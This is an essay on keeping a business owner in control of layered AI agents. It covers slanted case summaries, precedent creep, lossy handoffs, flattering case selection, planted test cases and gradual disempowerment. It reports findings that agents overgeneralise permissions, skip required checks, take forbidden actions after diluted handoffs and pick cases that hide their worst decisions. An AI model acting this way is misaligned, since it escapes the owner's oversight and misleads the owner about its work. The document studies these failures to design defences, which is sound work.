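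Such agreement also makes the model look better than it is. GPT-4's accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues checked it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The owner's ten random cases a day would have the same problem if each came with the question "Approve this refund?", which reveals what the agent did. Asking "What should happen here?" and then comparing the owner's answer with the agent's decision would be better.

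Recommendations also sway experts, though perhaps less than they sway these paid volunteers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and more under time pressure. The advice improved accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time it led an expert to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one. Advice can help a pathologist because the image has a right answer, but when the question is what the owner wants, the recommendation is only a guess.

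Suppose the owner went along with the agent 86% of the time, as the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did, and that the cases were yes-or-no decisions where the owner would otherwise be equally likely to give either answer. If they accepted every recommendation they already agreed with, they would also accept 72% of those they would have rejected on their own, since 86% is the average of 100% and 72%. An approval would then lower the chance that the owner wanted to refuse only from 50% to 42% (0.72 ÷ 1.72).

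*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that advice also discourages people from admitting doubt, even when the advice is wrong. Offering money for accuracy made participants override the advice more often, but they still said "I don't know" less than people without advice. This is only indirect evidence about hypothetical cases, but an owner may well defer more when nothing is at stake. Each case should therefore be labeled as real or hypothetical, and "I don't know" should be one of the answers.

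### Steering a ruling with true statements

An agent that writes a case can influence the ruling without lying. In a refund case, for example, it can say that the refund costs $10 or that refunds like it cost $22,000 a year. It can describe the customer as "loyal for six years" or "eleven days past a deadline that others met", and it can leave out the option of an exchange. The agent could do this without intending to if training on people's approvals shapes how it writes, as Mitchell and colleagues fear.

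Two recent experiments measured how far a language model can move people's judgments when someone instructs it to. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a model that argued either from fixed moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

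Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts they had rated leniently and a more lenient view of acts they had rated harshly. The lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 (d = 1.58) and the harsh ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1 (d = 0.74), and the changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about other things, so they probably didn't notice its influence. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could be extreme ratings moving back towards it by chance, though Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out.

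A short written case probably has less influence than a conversation with a model that is trying to persuade. But if the owner's view shifts, asking again two weeks later won't reveal the shift, because the owner may sincerely hold the new view by then.

### Limiting the influence of the agent that writes the case

The easiest protection is to ask for the ruling before showing the recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used a slider with no starting position to judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The retailer could copy this procedure by having the owner rule first, see what the agents would have done, and then keep or change the ruling. The pathologists' results suggest that advice can still sway people who have already made a judgment, so the agents should keep both rulings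 and learn mainly from the first. If the owner changes the ruling because of a fact they had missed, the case should have included that fact.

Asking first doesn't help if the description is slanted. A second agent could argue the other side, but it would have a lot of influence too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about 32% of participants reversed their judgment on one moral dilemma, and 37% on another, after reading a model's counterargument. If the second agent always spoke last, it might replace one slant with another. Giving both sides equal space and varying which comes first would be fairer. The experiment didn't test whether hearing both sides brings people closer to what they want, so a reversal is better evidence that the owner is unsure than that the second ruling is right.

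The retailer could also repeat a case in different words to see whether the ruling changes. A single changed ruling would be weak evidence that the wording mattered, since people change 24% of their answers on close cases even when the facts stay the same. If rewording doubled that rate to 48%, the retailer would need about 60 cases repeated in the same words and 60 in new words to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

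Trying both wordings on a language model is faster but less reliable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' verdicts are fairly stable under superficial changes in wording but depend heavily on whose point of view the story takes. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), emotional language reversed up to 20% of models' verdicts, while people showed no such systematic shift. A model would therefore raise false alarms about emotional wording, but it could help identify a case told entirely from the customer's side.

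Finally, each case should link to the raw record, including the customer's own message. The owner won't have time to read every record, but can open one a day, chosen at random by a program that the case-writing agents don't control. If 60 checks in a row find nothing important missing from the case, probably fewer than 5% of cases have such an omission. The record won't help if the agents choose which cases reach the owner.

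## Applying a few rulings across the whole hierarchy

The owner has refunded unworn boots for a regular customer on day 41, but refused a first-time customer on day 41 and the regular customer on day 75. Hundreds of agents that never saw these cases have to apply the owner's rulings. The retailer can keep the rulings as precedents and compare new returns with them, turn them into a written rule, or train a model to predict what the owner would decide.

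Courts use precedents both as cases to compare and as rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which likens AI models to judges, quotes a definition of a precedent as "an example or rule for subsequent cases". In practice, agents can apply an example only to cases that resemble it, but they can apply a rule to every case its words describe.

### Keeping rulings as precedents

*Case Repositories* (2023) was an early proposal to guide AI with precedents. Experts, the public and language models would together build a collection of judged cases to supplement written principles. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a procedure for using such a collection:

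- Retrieve the past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
- Decide for each whether it is a precedent or differs in some way that matters.
- Adopt the outcome of the precedents.

They applied it to removing Reddit comments and rating the toxicity of posts, for five groups of people. In four groups, language models that followed precedents matched the group's own judgments 21 to 33 percentage points more often than models that followed written guidelines. For people, the improvement in the same four groups was 16 to 23 points. When people read the precedents but decided freely, they did no better than with the guidelines, so it seems important that agents follow the precedents they select.

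The guidelines already existed, so the experiment doesn't show that precedents beat a rule drawn from the same cases. The procedure also needs many model calls, because Chen and Zhang retrieved 15 cases for each decision and made a separate call for each case. At that rate, the retailer would need 600 calls a day for its 40 slightly late returns and 166,500 for all its decisions. In some groups, though, three or five cases worked about as well as 15.

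Precedents can also influence a model in unwanted ways. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a refund or claims policy, a borderline request and three near-copies of that request as past cases. They varied the facts and recorded outcomes of the past cases separately. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request. Without any past cases, it approved the request 55% of the time.

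| Outcome recorded for the past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| Denied | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised approvals by about 42 points. But past cases that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new request, perhaps because the request looked weak beside them. The effect was about as large for requests that human judges would have approved. Even when the precedents had the right outcomes, approvals stayed below 55%. So the model might be less likely to refund a return made on day 45 if it sees three refunds for returns made on day 33 than if it sees no past cases.

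### Extracting a written rule

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) automates the step from choices to principles. A language model proposes principles that might explain a set of choices, and software groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests the principles against the choices and drops those that do badly. The measure of success is

- agreement = choices that a model reproduces from the principles ÷ all choices

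With only three rulings, many rules fit all of them, including "refund anyone who has shopped here for five years, up to day 60" and "refund anyone who returns fewer than one order in ten, up to day 41". The owner has to choose between such rules or correct them. *PolicyCraft* (2024) leaves this work to people. Members of a community vote on whether a case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy, and use the discussion to criticise and revise the policy. This would suit a retailer with several owners.

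A written rule takes a few minutes of the owner's time and then almost no effort to apply, especially if software can enforce it. In *Relic*'s experiments, new agents started on a fresh software product, some with rules an earlier team had developed. *Relic* reports that their programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when software also enforced them. A limit such as "no refund from day 75" therefore belongs in the payment software as well as in the agents' instructions.

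Nijkamp and colleagues report that the Salesforce agent described earlier, which keeps standing decisions in a file, kept track of its project through 47 context resets. Some lessons were also built into the software. When a worker stopped watching a job before the job had finished, a warning was added to every worker's instructions. When it happened again, the system began to block workers from stopping early, and the problem didn't recur. But this was one project, and it wasn't also run without standing decisions for comparison.

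The typical error is to write a rule broader than the ruling it is based on. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Of 599 notes the agents then wrote for future sessions, 93% were broader than the instruction. In later simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check 66% to 81% of the time with its notes, compared with less than 1% without them.

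Keeping the original conversation instead of a note helped, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still skipped the check 10% to 60% of the time. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

### Training a model of the owner

A learned model trains on the rulings and predicts the next one. Once trained, it takes little compute to run, and it gives a probability, which helps rank decisions for the owner's attention. But three rulings are far too few to train it, and the systems that learned someone's tastes from ten answers relied on data from other people.

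Training may take thousands of examples. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 2,808 to teach small models to allow an item whose restriction somebody had lifted while holding back a similar item that was still restricted. The trained models were safe in nearly every new test. But when the training examples left out the permitted items, one model's safe rate fell to 42%, from 82% before any training. An owner who rules mainly on cases they want to refuse could produce equally lopsided examples.

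A learned model typically errs by making a confident prediction on a subject that no ruling covers. The owner can't trace the prediction to a ruling and correct it, and withdrawing a ruling means retraining the model. The retailer should therefore rely on a written rule with its cases attached, and use a learned model only to suggest which decisions to show.

### How far a precedent should reach

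Whichever form the ruling takes, somebody has to decide how far from day 41 it applies. Baker and Mezzetti (2012), in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, study this problem for a court with limited time. Cases arrive at random points along a line, and an unknown cut-off on that line separates what the court should permit from what it should forbid. The court can't choose which cases arrive, but it can choose whether to investigate each one and learn the right answer, or save the effort and follow the nearest precedent.

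If the cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere between the last permitted case and the first forbidden one, then

- expected loss from following a precedent = cost of an error × distance from the precedent ÷ width of the uncertain range

Investigating is worthwhile once this exceeds the cost of an investigation. A court that cares only about the present should therefore let each precedent cover a distance of

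- width of the uncertain range × cost of investigating ÷ cost of an error

For regular customers, the uncertain range is the 34 days from day 41 to day 75. If a question costs $2.50 and an error costs $10, each ruling should extend a quarter of the way into that range, or 8.5 days. The agents should pay up to day 49, refuse from day 67 and ask about the days between. A court that also cares about the future investigates more, because each answer improves later decisions.

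In their 2010 working paper, Baker and Mezzetti prove that the court eventually finds the exact cut-off if investigating costs no more than half as much as an error. Otherwise it stops early and divides the remaining range down the middle. It stops when the uncertain share of the whole line falls to

- 4 × (1 − d) × (2C − L) ÷ (d × L)

where C is the cost of investigating, L is the cost of an error and d is how much the next period counts relative to this one. With C at $6, L at $10 and d at 0.9, the court stops when 9% of the line is still uncertain. It knows that some of its decisions will be wrong, but correcting them would cost more than it saved.

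A sensible court will also sometimes treat identical cases differently. Suppose the agents refuse a regular customer's return on day 67, and the owner then rules that another regular customer should get a refund on day 66. This narrows the uncertain range to nine days, and the new ruling covers returns up to day 68. The next customer who returns boots on day 67 gets a refund, although the owner never changed their mind. Baker and Mezzetti show that these inconsistencies become less likely as the court learns, but the customer who got no refund may still complain.

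### Where agents differ from a court

The basic tradeoff is the same for agents, and Baker and Mezzetti apply it to an employee who decides which grievances to pass to a superior. But their court discovers the right answer whenever it investigates, and the cut-off never changes. An owner may be forming the preference as they answer, in which case there is no cut-off to find. Unlike the court, the retailer doesn't have to wait for a useful case, because a selector can invent one, such as a return on day 58.

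The most serious difference is that the model has a single court, which adds nothing to its record when it follows a precedent without investigating. Agents' logs mix the owner's rulings with the agents' own extensions of them. If one agent pays a refund on day 49 and another treats that payment as a precedent, the uncertain range now seems to start at day 49. The same formula then allows refunds up to day 55, and after one more round, up to day 60. The agents could cite a precedent for each step, although the owner has approved nothing later than day 41. Every logged decision should therefore show whether the owner made it or an agent inferred it, and only the owner's decisions should count as precedents.

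Agents can also apply a ruling too broadly within one session. Tian and colleagues gave 13 small models queues of requests, including refunds that needed a manager's approval. After a model correctly allowed an item whose restriction no longer applied, it became more likely to allow a similar item that was still restricted. The most affected model allowed the restricted item in 53% of runs, compared with 5% when the earlier item was ordinary. An audit that looks for an earlier mistake would find none, because the model was right to allow the first item.

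Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of this effect in every model tested. The retailer's software could likewise mark each return as "covered", "not covered" or "ask the owner" before an agent sees it.

### Rulings that conflict or go out of date

Suppose the owner has also ruled that the shop never refunds worn boots, and a regular customer returns a worn pair on day 35. The agent shouldn't settle this by counting precedents, because ten rulings on late returns would then override the one on worn boots. Caputo describes judges choosing among equally well-supported readings of the precedents by considerations such as justice or policy. An agent that did this would be guessing at the owner's intent again. It should put the case on the owner's list with both rulings attached, so that the owner can rule on which one takes priority.

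If two rulings conflict on nearly identical facts, one may be a mistake or a recording error. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong records by reversing stored outcomes. Reversing a random quarter of them moved the model's decisions 18 points toward the errors, and reversing the ones the model was most likely to retrieve moved its decisions 40 points.

Having a model decide each retrieved case from scratch, without seeing the stored outcome, reduced the shift to 10 points or less. But on the measure Yao and colleagues had planned to use, the improvement was only 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal, and the checking model introduced errors of its own. The retailer shouldn't let a model overrule the owner's recorded answer, but it can ask the owner to confirm entries where the model disagrees.

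A ruling can also stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. An expiry date prevents this if it comes neither so soon that the owner keeps answering the same question nor so late that the agents follow an outdated ruling for months. If the owner's view changes at random, the average delay before a review reveals the change is half the time between reviews. Minimising the combined cost of reviews and wrong decisions gives

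- best time between reviews ≈ √(2 × cost of a review ÷ (daily chance of a change × daily loss after a change))

Suppose the owner changes their mind on such matters about once every two years, and each review takes one of the 30 places in their daily list of cases, a place worth $50. The late-refund ruling governs about six returns a day, so an outdated ruling would cost $60 a day. The best interval between reviews is then about 35 days. For a ruling that governs one return a month, it is more than a year. Reviewing a hundred rulings as important as the late-refund one would take about three of the 30 daily places.

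The entry should list the facts the ruling relied on, such as a refund costing the shop $10. If one of them changes before the date, software should send the ruling back to the owner.

### Passing a ruling down the layers

Meaning gets lost as messages pass down the hierarchy, as well as up it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which one agent correctly noticed that an action had to wait, such as sending a document that lacked security approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent acted on it. In one example, the model mentioned the missing approval in the handoff but called it a formality, and the next agent asked to send the document.

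When the handoff described the problem as someone else's responsibility, the requirement lost its force in 77% of cases and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 61%. After repeated summarising, the requirement lost its force in 97% of cases and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 32%. The experiment deliberately put handoffs under these pressures, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. When the handoff included the original requirement unchanged, the requirement always kept its force and no agent broke it.

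Sun and colleagues also repaired damaged handoffs by restoring four details: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve it and what to do meanwhile. This reduced forbidden actions from 85% to zero. The explicit instruction to stop mattered most. Without it, agents recognised the requirement in only 41% of runs, compared with over 90% when any one of the other details was missing.

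Telling the last agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions to under 2%, but it left the handoffs damaged for any other agent that used them. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites a related finding that sending constraints through a separate channel restores the ones agents lose when their context is compressed. The retailer should therefore keep rulings in one register that every agent can read. A managing agent can pass on an entry's number but shouldn't rewrite the entry.

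### The late-refund ruling in all three layers

The register entry for the owner's three rulings might look like this:

| Part | Entry 12 |
|---|---|
| Do | Refund in full |
| Scope | Unworn boots, days 31 to 49, from customers who place at least five orders a year and return at most one in ten |
| Don't | Refund first-time customers from day 41, or anyone from day 67. Don't advertise this policy or apply it to discounts. |
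| Ask the owner | Regular customers on days 50 to 66, and customers who are neither new nor regular |
| Based on | The owner's rulings on days 41 and 75, with links to the cases |
| Expires | After 35 days, or sooner if a refund costs the shop more than $15 |
| When it expires | Keep paying refunds within the scope until the owner answers |
| Who can change it | Only the owner |

Much of this goes beyond what the owner decided. They never said "five orders a year", and they ruled on day 41 rather than day 49. The entry should mark these parts as the agents' inferences.

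In the top layer, the customer-service agent budgets about $60 a day for the refunds. The marketing agent reads the same entry and learns that it must not promise late refunds in its emails. In the middle layer, the agent in charge of returns gives its ten agents the entry number. Software works out the day and the customer's record and marks each return.

In the bottom layer, an agent receives boots from a regular customer on day 45, refunds the customer, and logs the refund as an extension of entry 12. Another agent refuses a first-time customer's return, also on day 45. A third receives a regular customer's return on day 55, so it adds the case to the owner's list and tells the customer to expect an answer the next day.

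Within the first week, the owner gets a question that checks the most important inference. The regular customer's boots come back again, this time on day 48 with everything else the same, and the owner sees only "What should happen here?" If the owner pays, the same formula extends refunds to day 54. If the owner refuses, the agents should pay only up to day 42, ask about days 43 to 46 and refuse from day 47. The agents should also tell the owner how many refunds they have already paid beyond the new limit, so the owner can decide whether to let them stand.

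## Checking that the right decisions reached the principal

If the owner approves 29 of today's 30 cases, the agents may be doing well, or their worst decisions may never have reached the list. The second is a real danger when the agents under review also choose the cases. Even if the owner would reject nine in ten of the day's 11,100 decisions, the agents could fill the owner's daily list for 37 days with the remaining 1,110 without making a false statement.

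An agent can end up choosing flattering cases to show without planning to, because training that rewards approvals also rewards showing work that people will approve. The owner can detect unfair wording by comparing a case with the raw record, but this check won't reveal a flattering selection if every case shown is described accurately.

### When the owner can correct for the choice

Economists call this strategic sample selection. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare a reader who sees a few random observations with one who sees the highest few picked from a larger pool. The picked observations are sometimes more informative than the random ones.

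Suppose the owner scores an agent's decisions, and the scores scatter around the agent's true quality. If the scatter is normal, the best score from a large pool is a better guide to quality than a random score, because it varies less. If the scatter is exponential, which has a longer upper tail, the best score is a worse guide. The Gumbel distribution falls between the two. With Gumbel scatter, picking the best of k scores shifts the distribution up by ln k units without changing its shape, so the best of 50 decisions looks 3.9 units better than a random one. An owner who knows the pool size can subtract 3.9 and have as good a guide as a random score. An owner who thinks the agent picked from only ten decisions will subtract 2.3 and overrate the agent by 1.6.

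The owner therefore has to know that somebody chose the cases, what they were trying to show and how many cases they chose from in order to correct for the selection. Di Tillio and colleagues show in an earlier version of the paper that readers are generally worse off when they don't know the size of the pool. People also seem to correct badly in practice. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites evidence that people are not sceptical enough of selected facts. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on the same theory, the people choosing the sample behaved as predicted but the people judging it did not, and the choosers always gained from being able to choose.

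*When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) gives an example that fits the retailer. A good agent gets 95% of its decisions right and a bad one gets 5% right. Each makes 50 decisions, and the owner sees one of those decisions.

| Who chooses the decision | Good agent's looks right | Bad agent's looks right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Almost 100% of the time | 92% |
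| The agent, but only from orders that meet an arbitrary condition | Just over 90% | 12% |
| A program, at random | 95% | 5% |

One in twenty orders meets the arbitrary condition, which could be that the order number ends in 00, 20, 40, 60 or 80. Each agent then has only two or three decisions to choose from, so the bad agent usually has nothing good to show. The owner should announce the condition only after the agents have acted.

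If good work is rare, letting the agent choose which work to show can help. Suppose 5% of one marketing agent's emails are excellent, compared with 0.5% of another's. A batch of 50 emails has a 92% chance of including an excellent one if it comes from the first agent, but only a 22% chance if it comes from the second. The owner would learn almost nothing from a single random email. Asking for an agent's best work is therefore a reasonable way to test its ability, but a poor way to find out what it usually does.

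Even a perfect correction only improves the owner's estimate of how good the agents are. It can't reveal that they have been cancelling orders to hospital wards if nobody asked the owner about those cancellations.

### Random draws and planted cases

The owner's ten random cases a day are the simplest protection, provided no agent can influence them. A program outside the hierarchy should draw them after the day's list closes, and agents should be unable to edit an entry afterwards. If an agent could predict the draw, it could take more care over those decisions than the rest.

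Random cases are a slow way to check whether important decisions reach the owner. If 100 of the day's 11,100 decisions are important enough for the owner to see, a month of random cases will contain about three of them, and collecting 30 would take 11 months.

A faster check is to plant test cases at the bottom of the hierarchy and see whether the agents pass them up. This differs from planting errors in the owner's daily list, which tested the owner's attention. The retailer could create 20 test customers who each ask for something no ruling covers, such as delivery to a prison, and count the requests at each layer to see where they get lost. If each layer passes on 80% of what it should, about 16 requests will get past the first agent, 13 will get past its manager and 10 will reach the owner.

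With only 20 planted cases, the result is rough. If 10 reach the principal, the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even if all 20 do, the agents could be losing up to about 14% of such cases. The test also covers only the kinds of question that somebody thought to plant, and it will overstate how well agents do if they can recognise a test customer. Copying real requests and changing a few details makes test customers harder to recognise.

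### Estimating what two selectors both missed

A second selector can help estimate how many important decisions nobody found. Suppose the first selector finds 40 in a day's record and the second, working separately, finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second selector found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the decisions that the first one missed, its own 30 must be about 30% of all the important decisions, which makes about 100. In general,

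- estimated total = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

Together, the selectors found 58 different decisions (40 + 30 − 12) out of an estimated 100, so they missed about 42. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate of 100 is imprecise because the two selections shared only 12 decisions. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 130, so the selectors may have missed as few as 7 or as many as 72.

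False alarms can distort the estimate even more. Suppose ten decisions on each list turn out not to matter, and none of them appears on both lists. The selectors then found 30 and 20 important decisions, with the same 12 in common, and the estimated total falls from 100 to 50. The owner should therefore confirm that the listed decisions matter before anyone calculates the total. The 58 decisions amount to nearly two days' worth of cases, so this check is best run every month or two.

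The calculation assumes that the selectors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss the decisions that the first missed than the ones it found. Two selectors that run on the same model will probably break this assumption. Suppose there are 200 important decisions, but the model can recognise only 80 of them. If the selectors find 40 and 30 of those 80 independently, about 15 will be on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 80, which counts only the decisions that this model could have found. The retailer would think it had missed 25 decisions when it had missed 145.

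Using different models helps, but they may have learned from much the same text and so miss the same decisions. It is better if the selectors also work from different evidence. One could read the agents' logs while the other starts from customers' complaints, or a person could search part of the record by hand. The random cases provide a slow check on whether the selectors are independent. If the estimate of 100 is right, both selectors should have missed about 42% of the important decisions found at random. A much higher share over several months would suggest that they tend to miss the same ones.

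The selectors could also have opposite aims, with one choosing cases that favour the agents and the other looking for decisions the owner would overturn. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* cites earlier work in which opposed selection benefits the person deciding. But opposed selectors shouldn't be used to estimate the total, because they tend to choose different cases, which makes the estimate too high. If their 40 and 30 cases had only 4 in common, the formula would give 300.

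### Comparing predictions on chosen and random cases

The agents' predictions of the owner's rulings can also show how well the cases were chosen. A selector is supposed to look for doubtful decisions, so the agents should predict the owner's rulings less accurately on the selected cases than on random ones.

If the agents predict the owner's rulings more accurately on the cases they selected than on random ones, something is wrong. Suppose they correctly predict 57 of 60 rulings on selected cases but only 48 of 60 on random cases. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the agents have probably been asking about things they already know. They may not be hiding anything, since a selector with poor guesses about the owner's policy could produce the same pattern.

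This test can't reveal a type of decision that appears in neither set of cases. If neither set includes a case about prisons, for example, the agents could predict all 120 rulings correctly and still be wrong about prisons.

### Harm that appears only in the total

Even if all of these checks go well, the owner could still miss harm that comes from many decisions combined. Suppose the shop's delivery agents send each parcel by whichever courier is cheapest that day, and it is usually the same one. The owner approves every shipment they see. By December, that courier carries 88% of the shop's parcels, up from 35% in January, and it can raise its prices.

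Influence can build up in the same way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI system that can only give advice. Checking before launch that no single answer can do much harm doesn't show whether the user will gradually stop questioning the answers. An owner who changes one ruling a week to match the agents' recommendation may have a good reason each time, but after a year the agents may be setting the policy.

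The record contains enough information to notice these changes, but the owner judges one decision at a time and nobody asks about the total. The obvious remedy is to show the total beside each decision.

| The decision | The total beside it |
|---|---|
| Send this parcel by the cheapest courier | The same courier now carries 88% of parcels, up from 35% in January |
| Give this customer $5 for a late delivery | These credits have cost $61,000 this year, compared with $18,000 last year |
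| Refund these boots, as the agents recommend | The owner followed 95% of recommendations this month, compared with 70% in spring |

This solves much of the problem, because the owner can now set a rule for the total, such as "no courier may carry more than 60% of our parcels". No single agent sees all the shipments, so software has to keep count and alert the agents when the limit is near.

But someone has to choose the totals, and agents that wanted to look good could report the average delivery time and leave out the courier's share. The owner should pick some of the totals, and a program outside the hierarchy should calculate them. The comparison period matters too, because the courier's share grew by only about one percentage point a week and a weekly comparison would never have looked alarming. If the retailer tracks 100 totals and flags any change that chance would produce 5% of the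 time, the owner will get about five false alarms in every report.

Totals for one shop also can't show what many shops are doing together. If every shop's agents favour the same courier, the other couriers may close, even if no shop sends more than 60% of its parcels with any one company.

### Decisions that are too fast to wait

Some decisions are over before anyone can look at them. If two shops' pricing agents take turns undercutting each other by 1%, at one cut a second, a $64 pair of boots falls below the $35 the shop paid for them after 61 cuts, or about a minute. An owner who sees the case in an evening list can't stop that price war, though seeing it might help to prevent the next one.

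The owner can settle some of this in advance. A selector can ask the owner about a hypothetical price war, and the payment software can enforce the answer, such as never selling below cost. For situations that nobody foresaw, the software can limit how much the agents can do before someone checks. If it blocks further cuts to any price that has fallen by 10% within an hour, this price war ends after 11 cuts. The shop will sometimes lose sales because the limit stopped it from matching a rival's price cut that was worth matching.

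### Pressure from competitors who don't wait

A rival without such limits would make those sales. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of pressure could eventually take away humanity's influence over the future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and thinking. If AI replaces that work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Losses in one area then spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.

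Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly uncompetitive. They also doubt that people can closely oversee AI labour, given its speed, scale and complexity. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how delegation could reinforce itself. Once human deliberation looks like a drawback, delegating more seems rational, and people who decide less become worse at deciding. These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements.

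In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better and give them more effective control over their situation. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI, or end with a few people holding power rather than nobody. People would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. The change would be gradual, so people could respond as problems appeared.

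One of the paper's authors replied below the post that people with formal power may not keep real power. Much of what the British state does is in the king's name, but the king has little say in it. The author expects the AI systems of large institutions to serve the institutions rather than the people nominally in charge, who would end up approving whatever reached them. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed. That is a fair point about kings, but an owner who approves 30 well-chosen cases a day could lose influence much more quietly.

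Davidson's case for handing over decisions also depends on knowing that the AI is aligned. The retailer's owner would find this out largely from rulings on fresh random cases. Responding to problems as they appear requires someone to watch the right totals. So even an owner who agrees with Davidson has reason to keep looking at cases.

A separate disagreement is whether asking people is too slow. Some who share Kulveit and colleagues' worry argue that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, no organisation that waits hours for people to make an informed decision will survive. If two shops are identical except that one owner insists on staying in charge, and this makes that shop grow 1% more slowly each week, it will be 59% of its rival's size after a year. The opposing view is that staying in charge need not keep slowing the shop down. Aligned agents could run both shops equally fast,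 while the owner who stays in charge decides what the shop is for and how to spend its profits.

The second view seems more accurate for sampled decisions. Most of the owner's 30 cases are invented or come from decisions the agents have already made, so ruling on them delays nothing. The shop falls behind a faster rival only when an escalation holds up an action. The agents can include lost sales among the factors they weigh when deciding whether to ask, so they would go ahead with a small price change but still wait for the owner before dropping a supplier.

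*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion more generally. It proves that being willing to trust an agent with every possible decision requires almost perfect alignment. Delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational with much less alignment if the agent is accurate enough or can do things the person can't. For example, people let financial advisers invest their money despite fees they would rather not pay.

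Competitors can force the owner to change policies as well as to move faster. A rival that refuses all late returns may be able to charge less. The owner's decision to pay for them would still reach every agent, but the shop might not be able to afford it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. The owner can test on a small scale whether they could still take a decision back, for example by ordering the agents to move a fifth of the parcels to another courier for a week, then checking whether the totals change. If the other courier closed its local depot months ago because the shop had stopped using it, the order will come too late, even though the owner would have approved every shipment that led to the closure.
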